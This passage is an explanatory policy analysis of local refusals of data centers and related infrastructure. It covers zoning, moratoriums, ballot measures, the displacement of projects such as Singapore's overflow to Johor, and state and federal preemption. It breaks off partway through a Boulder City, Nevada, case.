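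The FMCSA has granted some specific permissions sooner, including a five-year exemption in October that lets self-driving trucks use flashing beacons instead of the warning triangles a driver would normally set out by hand. Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that a group representing independent truckers questioned whether the beacons were safe. States are writing their own rules amid public opposition and lawsuits, according to Chenoweth (2026) in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

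The American Trucking Associations supports a bill to keep vehicle safety regulations consistent across states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). This is a reasonable aim for brakes and sensors, since a truck can cross several states in a day. But if new federal standards displaced state safety rules, towns might be less able to use the safety exception in the 1994 law, though they would still have the exception for size and weight.

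The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists safety, regulatory certainty, innovation and cross-state corridors as the strategy's four objectives. None of these is about how much traffic a neighborhood should have to accept. A corridor could keep trucks on highways for most of a trip but still concentrate them on the streets around its terminals.

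### The Phoenix flight paths

Residents of Phoenix, Arizona, had more success against a change in air routes. In September 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced satellite-guided departure routes at the city's main airport. Satellite guidance lets planes follow precise paths, which can save fuel and time, but the new routes sent many more planes over historic neighborhoods. The FAA had treated the change as exempt from a full environmental review. It had consulted low-level airport staff but not the city's elected leaders or the public.

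The city and several neighborhood associations sued. In August 2017 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in their favor, finding that the FAA had acted arbitrarily and broken environmental and historic preservation laws. The following year the agency returned westbound departures to paths close to the old ones.

The court left open the possibility of flights over those neighborhoods but required the FAA to consult the right people and study the effects properly before moving the noise. Those duties apply because a federal agency sets flight paths. A navigation company can change its routes overnight without asking any agency, so people on a street like Hall Lane have no comparable decision to challenge.

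## How towns, counties and voters approve or refuse data centers

A data center developer, unlike a navigation company, usually needs permission from a local government, so residents can influence the decision or try to overturn it. Their chances of success depend largely on the zoning rules that already apply to the site.

### From the zoning code to a vote

A zoning code can treat data centers in three ways, depending on the district.

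| Status of data centers on the parcel | Who decides | Grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by right | Planning staff | The plan breaks a written standard, such as a height limit |
| Allowed as a conditional use | A board, after a public hearing | The project fails a test in the code, such as compatibility with nearby homes |
| Not allowed without rezoning | The council, after a planning review and a public hearing | Almost any reasonable planning concern |

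Where zoning allows data centers by right, a developer may never face a public vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, ended by-right approval by making data centers a conditional use, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local pauses on data centers and energy projects.

Courts rarely overturn a council's refusal to rezone land. Since a 1926 Supreme Court case about the village of Euclid, Ohio, they have upheld zoning decisions as long as reasonable people could disagree about them. A board that refuses a conditional-use permit has less freedom, because it must apply the tests in the zoning code to the evidence from the hearing. The board may give more weight to a resident's noise measurements than to a long petition, while a council deciding on a rezoning can respond to the petition itself. Whoever loses can usually appeal to a court, sometimes after going to a local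 appeals board.

Many states also let residents collect signatures to put a question on the ballot. Voters decide in a referendum whether to keep or cancel a measure the council has passed, and in an initiative whether to adopt a new rule. Referendums generally apply to legislative decisions such as a rezoning, but not to permits.

Councils and residents sometimes fight over whether to hold a vote. In Trenton, Ohio, the city council refused to put a proposed data center ban on the ballot because fewer than 820 people had signed the petition. The state Supreme Court ordered a vote anyway, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. In Ashville, Ohio, the council approved preliminary terms with the developer EdgeConneX as an emergency measure. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*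 reports that the village still had to send residents' referendum petition to the board. Voters rejected the terms in November 2026.

### Which projects a moratorium can stop

Many zoning codes don't mention data centers. Bommarito found that local governments most often cited this gap as their reason for a moratorium, which gives them time to write rules. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a suitable zoning district. After its moratorium, White County, Indiana, allowed generator testing only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. and required a 20-year guarantee of nearby homes' value.

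Thirteen states have laws that expressly allow local governments to impose moratoriums, and many others allow them by implication, but Pennsylvania and Virginia don't allow them.

A moratorium generally can't stop a project that has vested, meaning the developer has gained a legal right to go ahead under the old rules. States differ on when this happens. Suppose a developer applies for a permit in March, receives it in May and pours the foundations in July. An April moratorium would stop the project in a state where rights vest with the permit, but not in one where they vest with the application. In a state that also requires substantial construction, even a June moratorium could stop it. Buying land or paying for studies usually isn't enough to vest a project.

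Developers in Ohio, such as K-Nova in a dispute covered by the Scioto Post, argue that their rights vest on the day they apply. That date can itself be disputed. In Lordstown, Ohio, developers say they submitted plans for a $3.6 billion data center on October 20, 2025, two weeks before the village council voted 6–0 for a ban, according to The Business Journal's *Developers Petition Ohio Supreme Court in Lordstown Data Center Project*. They asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village review the plans. WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court* reported that the village denied blocking the project improperly and said it had repealed the ban, but admitted that illness had closed its zoning office on October 20 and 21.

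A developer without a vested right can still argue that a moratorium takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court made such claims hard to win in 2002, when it ruled 6–3 that two moratoriums near Lake Tahoe, lasting about 32 months in total, did not automatically require compensation. Courts instead weigh the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action. The justices also advised special skepticism about moratoriums longer than a year. A one-year pause on all data centers is therefore much safer for a county than one it keeps renewing or aims at a single company.

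### What developers argue when they sue

The developer Eco TIP West has used these rules to sue Chatham County, North Carolina, over a 12-month moratorium that blocked its planned 750 MW data center on land zoned for heavy industry. The company says it had already invested $11 million, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

In its complaint, Eco TIP (2026) argues that its right to build vested before the moratorium. The company had asked county officials to confirm that a data center was allowed on the land by right, because it needed proof to reserve electricity from Duke Energy. The county confirmed this and issued a zoning permit. Eco TIP says the permit gave it vested rights under state law, and that the US and North Carolina constitutions protect those rights as property. It also alleges that officials met privately with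 opponents before January 20, 2026, and decided to stop all data centers.

The case probably depends on what the permit covered. If it approved the project, Eco TIP has a strong claim. If it only confirmed that the zoning allowed data centers, the county can argue that the project still needed other approvals when the rules changed. The allegation about closed meetings matters less to this claim, though it could help show that the county never meant to use the moratorium for study. Eco TIP could win the right to build while the moratorium still applied to everyone else.

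Other developers have sued on different grounds. A builder alleged violations of equal protection and free speech in a $300 million lawsuit after Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers and denied the builder's application, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). In Michigan, local landowners and an affiliate of the developer Related Digital sued Saline Township for refusing to rezone 575 acres. They called the refusal exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. Bommarito notes that a utility has since won approval to supply a 1,383 MW data center in the township.

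A developer's lawsuit can also change a county's policy without a ruling. In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium outside city limits. The developer RCM Hill sued, and its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) says it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million securing the right to buy over 800 acres and permission to build a 1,235 MW data center. Within about a month of the vote, the county repealed the moratorium and adopted new approval procedures, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

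### How many places have refused

Bommarito found 222 moratoriums on data centers, renewable energy and battery storage in 30 states by April 2026. About 207 of them covered data centers. The count includes some that were only proposed or pending, so fewer were in force. Of the moratoriums with a known date, 59 came from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

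State governments have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to the policy tracking firm MultiState. On July 14, 2026, New York ordered a pause on permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. Aton found other governors and state lawmakers reluctant to follow.

Where voters have had the chance to decide, they have been the least hesitant to limit data centers. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an anti-data-center referendum by roughly two to one, the first in the country according to Katzenberger (2026) in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, which Bonatesta (2026) categorized for the elections website Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center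 development*.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantee | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favor | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or another step toward building at a particular site | 6 | Defeated |
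| Stricter review of large projects | 1 | Defeated |

By mid-November 2026, voters had supported limits on data centers in 46 of 47 measures, including all six decided earlier in the year, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The only result that favored data centers was in Harwood, North Dakota.

On December 1, by contrast, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). The bonds were split between two measures, so the count is now 46 out of 49. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium, and on December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on data centers of 25 MW or more.

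Data center questions tend to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project and residents dislike it enough to collect signatures, so the towns that voted are not a random sample of American towns. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives. Towns that welcomed a data center or never received a proposal mostly don't appear in the count. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and that nine of the 41 had no legal force. The results are good evidence that organized opponents usually win these votes, but we can't infer from them how many towns would refuse a data center.

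The two exceptions are also hard to interpret. Harwood's measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, and it also covered other large projects. Clarksville's voters decided how to finance a project already under construction, not whether to allow it.

Polls also include people who never vote on a measure. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) reports that 44% of respondents in a national poll from September 2025 would welcome a data center nearby. That poll predates all the ballot measures, so opinion may have changed since. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction, Trapnell reported. Some of them may want a data center once better rules are in place. Ohio has also had more local disputes than most states, so the figure is a poor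 guide to national opinion.

### How informed and free the consent is

A yes vote means less if officials didn't understand the project or felt unable to refuse. A small planning staff has to check a large developer's claims about noise, water, electricity and tax revenue, often within a few months and sometimes after local officials have signed nondisclosure agreements.

Gaps in the moratoriums suggest that local governments are stretched. Bommarito examined 348 moratoriums, most concerning data centers. About 59% did not define what they restricted, 77% had no exemptions, and 25% gave no factual reasons for the pause. A developer could call its building a "server farm" to escape a moratorium that doesn't define "data center", or sue because the county made no exception for projects it had already approved. Some local governments may have left these provisions out on purpose, but hurried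 drafting with little legal help is a more likely explanation for most.

In November, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure that would have required an independent professional review, more public information, a hearing and written findings for future large projects. The vote was 325 to 105, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The council had rezoned 320 acres for Applied Digital in September 2025, and one supporter of the measure said the project's speed had "blindsided" residents. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the reviews would have been too expensive for a city of Harwood's size. Supporters said a campaign against the measure played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

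If a town can't afford professional advisers, someone else, such as the developer, could pay for them. In Ashville, EdgeConneX agreed to give the village $50,000 to $100,000 to hire advisers. This is fairer than making residents pay to check a company's claims, but the same terms exempted the project from the village's moratorium, and advice is more useful before a town makes such a concession. Developer funding also raises doubts about the advisers' independence unless the town chooses them and can keep paying them if they recommend refusal.

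The Data Center Community Empowerment Act, proposed in November 2026, would fund independent expertise for communities, so small towns would not have to pay for it themselves or depend on the developer. It would help most if the experts arrived before officials rezoned the land or signed an agreement. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) reports that opposition in Clarksville began only after developers started clearing trees. By the time residents voted on the bonds, no adviser could have given them the choice they would have had a year earlier.

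Expertise also doesn't remove the threat of a lawsuit. A small township that faces a $300 million claim may approve a project it would otherwise refuse, even if it would probably win in court. One Saline Township resident called the suit there bullying. But landowners need some protection too, because building anything would be risky if a county could cancel a valid permit whenever public opinion changed. Setting clear zoning rules before anyone applies would protect both sides better than a long court case.

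### The case for a local veto

One argument for letting host communities refuse data centers is that residents know things a distant agency may miss, such as which wells run low in August or which road the school buses use. They know less about regional electricity prices or where exhaust drifts, so this argument better supports a strong local role in decisions about noise, land and roads than in decisions about the grid.

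The power to refuse also lets a town bargain. Suppose a data center is worth $50 million a year to its developer and would cost the host town $10 million in noise, traffic and strain on services. A town with a veto could ask for anything between those amounts, in money or in quieter equipment. Its bargaining power shrinks if a neighboring town would accept $12 million, and an inexperienced council may settle for much less than the developer would have paid. But without a veto, the town may get nothing.

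Legitimacy is another argument for letting residents decide. People who will live beside a data center for decades have a stronger claim to decide than people who only use it, and they may accept an outcome they dislike more readily if they had a real chance to prevent it. But a majority can't settle by vote what it owes to a landowner who followed the rules, or to people outside the town.

### The case against it

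The most common objection to letting towns decide is that one town can block something that benefits millions of people. This is a bigger problem when a project needs approval from many towns than when it needs only one. Suppose a developer can choose among ten towns, each with a 20% chance of saying yes. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if a power line must cross all ten towns, and each has an 80% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them accept is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

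A local veto is therefore easier to defend for data centers than for the power lines that supply them. But towns copy each other's decisions, and if one refusal makes the next more likely, a developer may run out of suitable sites sooner than this calculation suggests.

Low turnout is another concern, because it can let a small group bind a whole city. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The city has 60,000 people (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*), so about one in five voted, though many of the rest were too young or otherwise ineligible. To reverse the result, the eligible people who stayed home would have had to oppose the ban by a margin of almost 9,000. Council elections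 often have low turnout too, and then a handful of members make the decision. The stronger complaint about the ban is that only another public vote can lift it, even if data centers become much quieter and cleaner.

The hardest objection to answer is that a host community can approve a project that harms its neighbors, as in the invented example of the downwind county. Ashville's preliminary terms covered a gas power plant as well as two data centers, but only village residents could vote on them. Giving every affected town a veto would protect people downwind, but it would also make a data center as easy to block as the power line.

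## How a refusal in one place sends projects to another

A town can also harm other places by refusing a data center, because the developer may build it where it does more damage. Displacement means building a refused project, or placing an avoided burden, somewhere else. Meta's moderation work moved this way from Nairobi to Ghana. Data centers are hard to move once built, but before construction a developer may have little invested in a site beyond an option on the land.

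### When a refusal lowers total harm

The displacement rate, d, measures how much of the refused capacity comes back:

d = capacity built elsewhere because of the refusal ÷ capacity refused

If a town refuses 100 MW and the developer builds 60 MW in another county instead, d is 0.6. Let h₁ be the harm per megawatt in the place that refuses and h₂ the harm per megawatt in the place that receives the project. Refusing Q megawatts avoids harm of Qh₁ and adds harm of dQh₂, so the total falls only if:

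d < h₁ ÷ h₂

If the harm per megawatt is 1 in the refusing place and 2 in the receiving place, a refusal reduces total harm only if d, the share of the refused capacity that moves to the receiving place, is below one half. The table shows what happens after a refusal of 100 MW.

| Built elsewhere | d | Harm avoided | Harm added | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
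| 50 MW | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 MW | 0.8 | 100 | 160 | +60 |

If the receiving place suffers less harm per megawatt, a refusal can lower total harm even when the whole project moves. Among the grid regions that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues studied, the dirtiest has about four times as much air pollution damage per MWh as the cleanest. A refusal in the cleanest region would therefore raise the damage if more than about a quarter of the capacity went to the dirtiest. Moving a project a few miles on the same grid hardly changes which power plants run, so the difference in harm depends mostly on noise, water and any on-site generation.

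Distance may do little to stop projects from moving. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models companies building new data centers where power and other resources are plentiful and sending computing jobs there. In the model, more than 95% of the capacity that would otherwise wait for a grid connection could open by 2030. Halving the permitted delay for users, from 100 to 50 milliseconds, raised the share still waiting by only about 3%. The moves cut carbon dioxide emissions from new data centers by 37.9% overall, but moving capacity from Europe to North Africa added 16.8 million tons a year. The model sets no limit on fiber capacity, so it probably somewhat overstates how easy moving is.

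### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore has about 100 data centers on a small island. Fulcrum, a Southeast Asian analysis site, reports that the government halted new ones in 2019 because of their demand for water and electricity. The government relaxed the halt in July 2022 and awarded 80 MW to four applicants the next year, according to *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

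The Malaysian state of Johor, across a one-kilometer causeway from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centers running around 2020, according to Mallesons, another law firm. By the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 MW, with 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

Some of the harms also moved from Singapore to Johor. In Gelang Patah, a 15-hectare construction site stands 150 meters from homes, and residents complained of heavy dust and trouble breathing, according to IntelliNews' *Malaysia shifts from Singapore overflow hub to regional AI data centre powerhouse* (2026). Some companies put up dust netting and switched to reclaimed water. A member of Johor's assembly raised concerns about the data centers' water use, with complaints about supply disruptions growing every year.

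In November 2025 Johor's government said it would stop approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers. *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, quotes an official as saying that these could use up to 50 million liters of water a day, as much as 200 times what higher tiers use. Tiers normally rank how well a data center keeps running when equipment fails, not how it cools its servers, so refusing the lower tiers was an indirect way to save water. The decision also came late, since the state had already approved 51 projects, 17 of which were operating.

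The state also asked companies to put off expanding water-cooled systems until mid-2027, according to AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*. Officials said Johor had enough water, but too little of it reached the south, where most foreign investment goes. They expected new works to carry more water there by mid-2027. Until then, companies could use air cooling or other technologies.

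A year later, a state official told the assembly that Johor's 19 operating data centers used only 1.05% of its treated water, according to The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026). EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) reported that this was about 21 million liters a day and that the companies had asked for 73 million. All 19 together use less than half the 50 million liters that the earlier official said one low-tier data center could use, so that figure probably describes an extreme design.

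The 1.05% is an average for the whole state and a poor guide to the share in the south. If the capacity planned and under construction used water at the same rate, the share would rise to about 4%. Dry taps in Johor also have other causes. A sand mining accident in November 2025 cut off water to many residents for up to 12 hours, and officials blamed drought for low reservoirs in 2026. The criticism of the planning is stronger. *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (Alhadjri, 2026) reports that a federal minister told parliament in October 2026 that states sometimes approve data centers without considering the available water.

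### How much of the boom the pause caused

Fulcrum calls Singapore's pause the catalyst for Johor's boom, but also mentions cheaper land and construction, and Chinese companies looking for a neutral country. Building a data centre in Singapore costs $14.53 per watt, or about $1.45 billion for 100 MW, which is more than anywhere except Tokyo. Some companies would have considered Johor even if Singapore had never paused.

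The timing fits more than one explanation. The property site EdgeProp reports that the boom gained traction at the end of 2022. That was a few months after Singapore relaxed its pause, and just as ChatGPT set off a surge in demand for AI. But Singapore still limited new capacity, to 60 MW a year by EdgeProp's account, so developers still had a reason to build in Johor.

A rough calculation suggests that the pause alone can't explain the size of the boom. Suppose Singapore would otherwise have added 100 MW in each of the three years, and all of it went to Johor instead. That would account for 300 MW, or 27% of the 1,100 MW that Johor gained. The rest would have to come from Singapore's later limits, Johor's own attractions, or AI demand that was never headed for Singapore.

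Johor's data centre boom also continued after electricity for the state's largest users became 10% to 15% more expensive in 2025. A director at a credit rating firm told EdgeProp that Johor still benefited from being close to Singapore. She did not consider cost the main factor in choosing a site. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces events from 2017 to 2026 and finds that AI developments abroad and domestic factors contributed to the boom together. Singapore's limits probably explain why so much of the growth went to Johor and not somewhere farther away, while cheap land and AI demand explain more of its size.

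The overflow from Singapore to Johor is likely to continue. In August 2026 Singapore provisionally awarded 50 MW of data centre capacity each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, after receiving more than 20 proposals, according to EDB, its economic development agency. Applicants had to get at least half their power from green sources. Fitch Ratings expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, where Singapore's green power rule does not apply.

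Malaysia now also turns projects away. In 2024, its federal government effectively stopped approving data centers unrelated to AI, and IntelliNews reports that Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines are taking that work. The Star's *Can't cook or shower* (2026) reports that residents of Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, were protesting against data centers in November 2026 after their taps ran dry. The protests follow the same pattern as the complaints in Johor, but they don't establish that data centers caused the shortage.

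### American projects that carried on nearby

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, rezoned 290 acres outside Tucson for a data center campus called Project Blue. They agreed to sell the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure, on the condition that Tucson annex it, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. AZ Luminaria (2025) reported that annexation would have given the campus access to city water. In August the city council unanimously refused to annex the land.

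The developer waived the condition and went ahead under the county's authority, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). An application for the project's power supply appeared within three weeks. County supervisor Andrés Cano told his followers it was "designed to bypass our community's will", AZ Luminaria reported. On December 3 the state's utility regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), approved the power agreement 4–1. The county supervisors approved a binding agreement with the developer 3–2, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*.

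The refusal changed which government was in charge of the project but not where it would be built. If the developer builds the campus at its original size, d will be 1. The city kept its water but gave up some influence, because it also declined to negotiate a development agreement that could have bound the developer to its promise to offset its water use gallon for gallon.

In 2025, the town of Tarboro, North Carolina, denied Energy Storage Solutions a permit for a 300 MW data center. The company appealed, according to Baxtel's data center listing *Energy Storage Solutions*, and proposed another about five miles away in Kingsboro. Carolina Public Press reported that the Kingsboro campus would have drawn 900 MW, three times as much as the Tarboro project, and that Edgecombe County changed its zoning to allow data centers. The company did not build the campus.

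But the developer withdrew its offer for the land in July 2026, according to *Developer withdraws offer for data-center land purchase* (2026) by Sound Rivers, an environmental group that credits local campaigners with the withdrawal. The county has also adopted a two-year moratorium. So far, d for Tarboro's refusal appears to be zero, although the company could still build somewhere else.

Neither case is necessarily typical. After officials in Montour County, Pennsylvania, refused to rezone land for Amazon data centers, analysts expected the companies either to try again there or to find another site in the state (Kearney, 2026, *Local Regulators Deny Rezoning Request for Pennsylvania Data Center Development*). Other refusals may not block any project. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Carolina Journal he doubted that local moratoriums would have much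 practical effect, because few places have the power, water and land a data center needs.

National figures partly support his doubt. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) matched 2,191 projects to 603 local restrictions adopted by October 2026. Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded project to refuse.

Of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, 18 had started construction, compared with 370 of the 788 other projects. But most of the 110 were newer. After adjusting for announcement date and size, Miklian found that they were about 8 percentage points less likely to have started construction, with a 95% interval from 17 points less likely to 2 points more likely. Ten of the 24 cancellations among the 110 came before the restriction, so the restriction can't have caused them.

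Refusals may also spread to the places where a project would go next. In the three months after a county adopted its first restriction, neighboring counties with the same opposition group adopted their own in 5 of 54 monthly observations, compared with about one in 900 overall. The adjusted estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. If the effect is real, a developer that loses in one county may have to look much farther away or give up.

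### A national moratorium or competition between places

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Moratoriums* that local pauses may push data centers into neighboring areas with weaker protections. It cites xAI's expansion from Memphis to Southaven, which left Memphis residents breathing the exhaust. The institute therefore wants a temporary national moratorium while governments write rules, but would let states and towns keep stricter ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a halt until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

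A national moratorium would stop projects from moving between counties, but not from leaving the country. Singapore's pause was national, and projects could still move to neighboring Johor, in Malaysia. American companies seem more likely to choose countries like Malaysia than China. Microsoft and Google have each committed more than $2 billion to Malaysia. The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* nevertheless argues that making it harder to build in the United States would help China.

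The United States would be much harder to replace than Singapore, though. Han and colleagues' projections imply that American data centers will need roughly 3 to 9 GW more power every year through 2028. Johor has 3.1 GW in total planned or under construction. Other countries could take some of the refused projects but would struggle to absorb most of them quickly. A long halt would therefore probably reduce the harm, but it would also delay whatever the data centers were meant to provide.

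By contrast, Christian Britschgi argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026 that federalism is data centers' best hope. Housing advocates have had some success in getting states to overrule local opposition, but Britschgi doubts this will work for data centers because governors are now restricting them too. If places decide for themselves, a developer needs only one to agree. The head of North Carolina's chamber of commerce similarly told Carolina Journal that "capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome."

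Competition has an advantage when the host bears most of the harm and understands it. A county with spare power and an empty industrial park may gain from a project that would make life miserable in a crowded suburb. But a county may accept one because it has weak rules or too few staff to check the developer's claims. Competition can then send projects to places where each megawatt does more harm.

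Common minimum standards would partly solve this problem without stopping construction. In the first example, refusing a project raised total harm if more than half of it moved. If a standard cut the receiving place's harm per megawatt from 2 to 1, refusal would lower total harm unless the whole project moved. The standard would also help places that had not refused a project.

### What data would measure displacement

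Nobody has a reliable estimate of d for American data centers. To calculate one, researchers would need to know the size of each refused project, the company behind it, its intended customer, and what the two built over the next several years. Shell companies and nondisclosure agreements hide much of this information. Utilities could help by giving each request for power an identifier that stayed with the project if it moved.

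Duplicate proposals make displacement harder to measure. Suppose a developer wants to build one 100 MW data center and applies in three towns, two of which refuse. Dividing the 100 MW built in the third town by the 200 MW refused gives a d of 0.5, but the developer might have chosen the third town anyway, in which case the refusals displaced nothing.

Researchers could find out what would have happened without a refusal by comparing counties whose boards narrowly refused a project with counties whose boards narrowly approved a similar one. They could then track how much capacity companies added nearby and in the rest of the country. Ballot measures would be less useful for this, because the restrictive side won at least 60% of the vote in all 42 of the November 2026 questions that Miklian examined.

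The comparison would also take time. Only 15 of the projects facing early restrictions in Miklian's data had a full year of follow-up, and a year is too short to tell a delayed project from one that has moved or been abandoned. Projects that reappear a few miles away are the easiest to trace, so early estimates will probably miss those that went to another state or abroad.

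## How states and national governments override local decisions

A town's refusal to allow a data center is final only if no higher government can override it. An American state can usually do so by passing an ordinary law. The federal government needs a constitutional power to do so, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute overrides local decisions about where data centers go. However, the federal government can approve data centers on its own land and has begun to do so.

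### Three kinds of preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state and local law. Courts sort the cases into three kinds.

Express preemption is the simplest form of preemption. Congress states in a statute which state or local rules it displaces, as it did with rules on trucking companies' routes and services.

In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules. A state can't set its own radiation safety limits for nuclear reactors, even if they are stricter. But a state can sometimes restrict reactors for other reasons. In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the halt in 1983 because the state's concern was the cost of unfinished waste plans, not radiation.

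Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both laws, or when the lower law obstructs the higher law's purpose. If a federal permit required a data center to test its generators every month and a county banned the tests, the federal requirement would override the ban. Conflicts of purpose are harder to predict. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a driver couldn't sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.

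None of this helps a developer much against a town that won't rezone its land. No federal statute mentions such refusals. The federal government doesn't regulate where data centers go on private land, so a local ban doesn't intrude on an area of federal regulation. A developer can also obey both the ban and federal law by building somewhere else. A president who wants faster construction can't override a zoning code unless Congress or the Constitution has granted the power to do so.

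States can override local decisions much more freely than Congress can. In 1906 Pennsylvania let Pittsburgh absorb the neighboring city of Allegheny after a combined vote, although most of Allegheny's voters opposed it. The Supreme Court allowed it the next year, reasoning that a city has only the powers its state gives it. Congress must base each law on a power the Constitution gives it. Courts also hesitate to read a federal statute as displacing a traditional state power, such as control over land use, unless the statute makes this clear.

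State constitutions set some limits on these overrides, and many give cities a right to govern their own affairs. In 2012 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring towns to allow gas drilling in every zoning district. The state's Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2013, partly because Pennsylvania's constitution protects a right to clean air and water. A data center developer who relies on a state override may therefore lose in state court.

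### State laws that remove or protect local power

West Virginia's 2025 law goes furthest, banning local limits on data centers that the state certifies. As passed, it also gave the host county only 30% of the property tax from these projects. Neighbors can still comment on a certified project's air permit, but their council can't restrict the project by setting a noise limit or a minimum distance from homes.

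South Dakota, by contrast, passed a law in 2026 that protects local zoning power over data centers. Counties there already had zoning power, but without the law a developer could argue that the state's rules on utilities or economic development implicitly overrode a county's zoning. The protection is weaker than a constitutional right, since a later legislature can repeal it.

Many overrides are milder than West Virginia's. Some states make local governments process permits faster or restrict their reasons for refusing, according to The Regulatory Review. Local governments still make the decision under these rules, but refusing is harder. A planning office with two employees, for example, may be unable to meet a deadline of a few weeks.

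The next test of state power over local decisions may come in Texas. *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026) reported that San Marcos had made data centers ineligible under its zoning laws because of fears about water and energy, and that a state senator promised to challenge the ban. Texas has overruled a city before. In November 2014, voters in Denton banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting gas. About six months later, the legislature took away cities' power to pass such bans, and Denton repealed its own.

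San Marcos may do better because the politics have changed. Governor Greg Abbott has announced his own moratorium until regulators can audit every data center project in Texas, according to *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* (Hoplamazian, 2026).

A statewide pause also overrides local decisions. When New York stopped issuing permits for large data centers, all towns lost their say, including those that wanted one. Anyone who objects to West Virginia's law because it ignores local consent has some reason to object to New York's order too, although a temporary pause is easier to undo than a finished building.

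### Boulder City and federal land

Local zoning generally doesn't control what the federal government allows on its own land. This matters most in the West. The federal government manages about 80% of Nevada, so a developer that meets opposition in a Nevada town may find federal land nearby.

In January 2026, Townsite Solar 2 asked Boulder City, a town of fewer than 15,000 people near Las Vegas, for permission to build a data center. Plautz (2026) reported in *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center* that the facility would draw up to 167 MW, more power than 75,000 homes use. The company planned to cool the servers with air and connect to a nearby substation instead of the city's power network.

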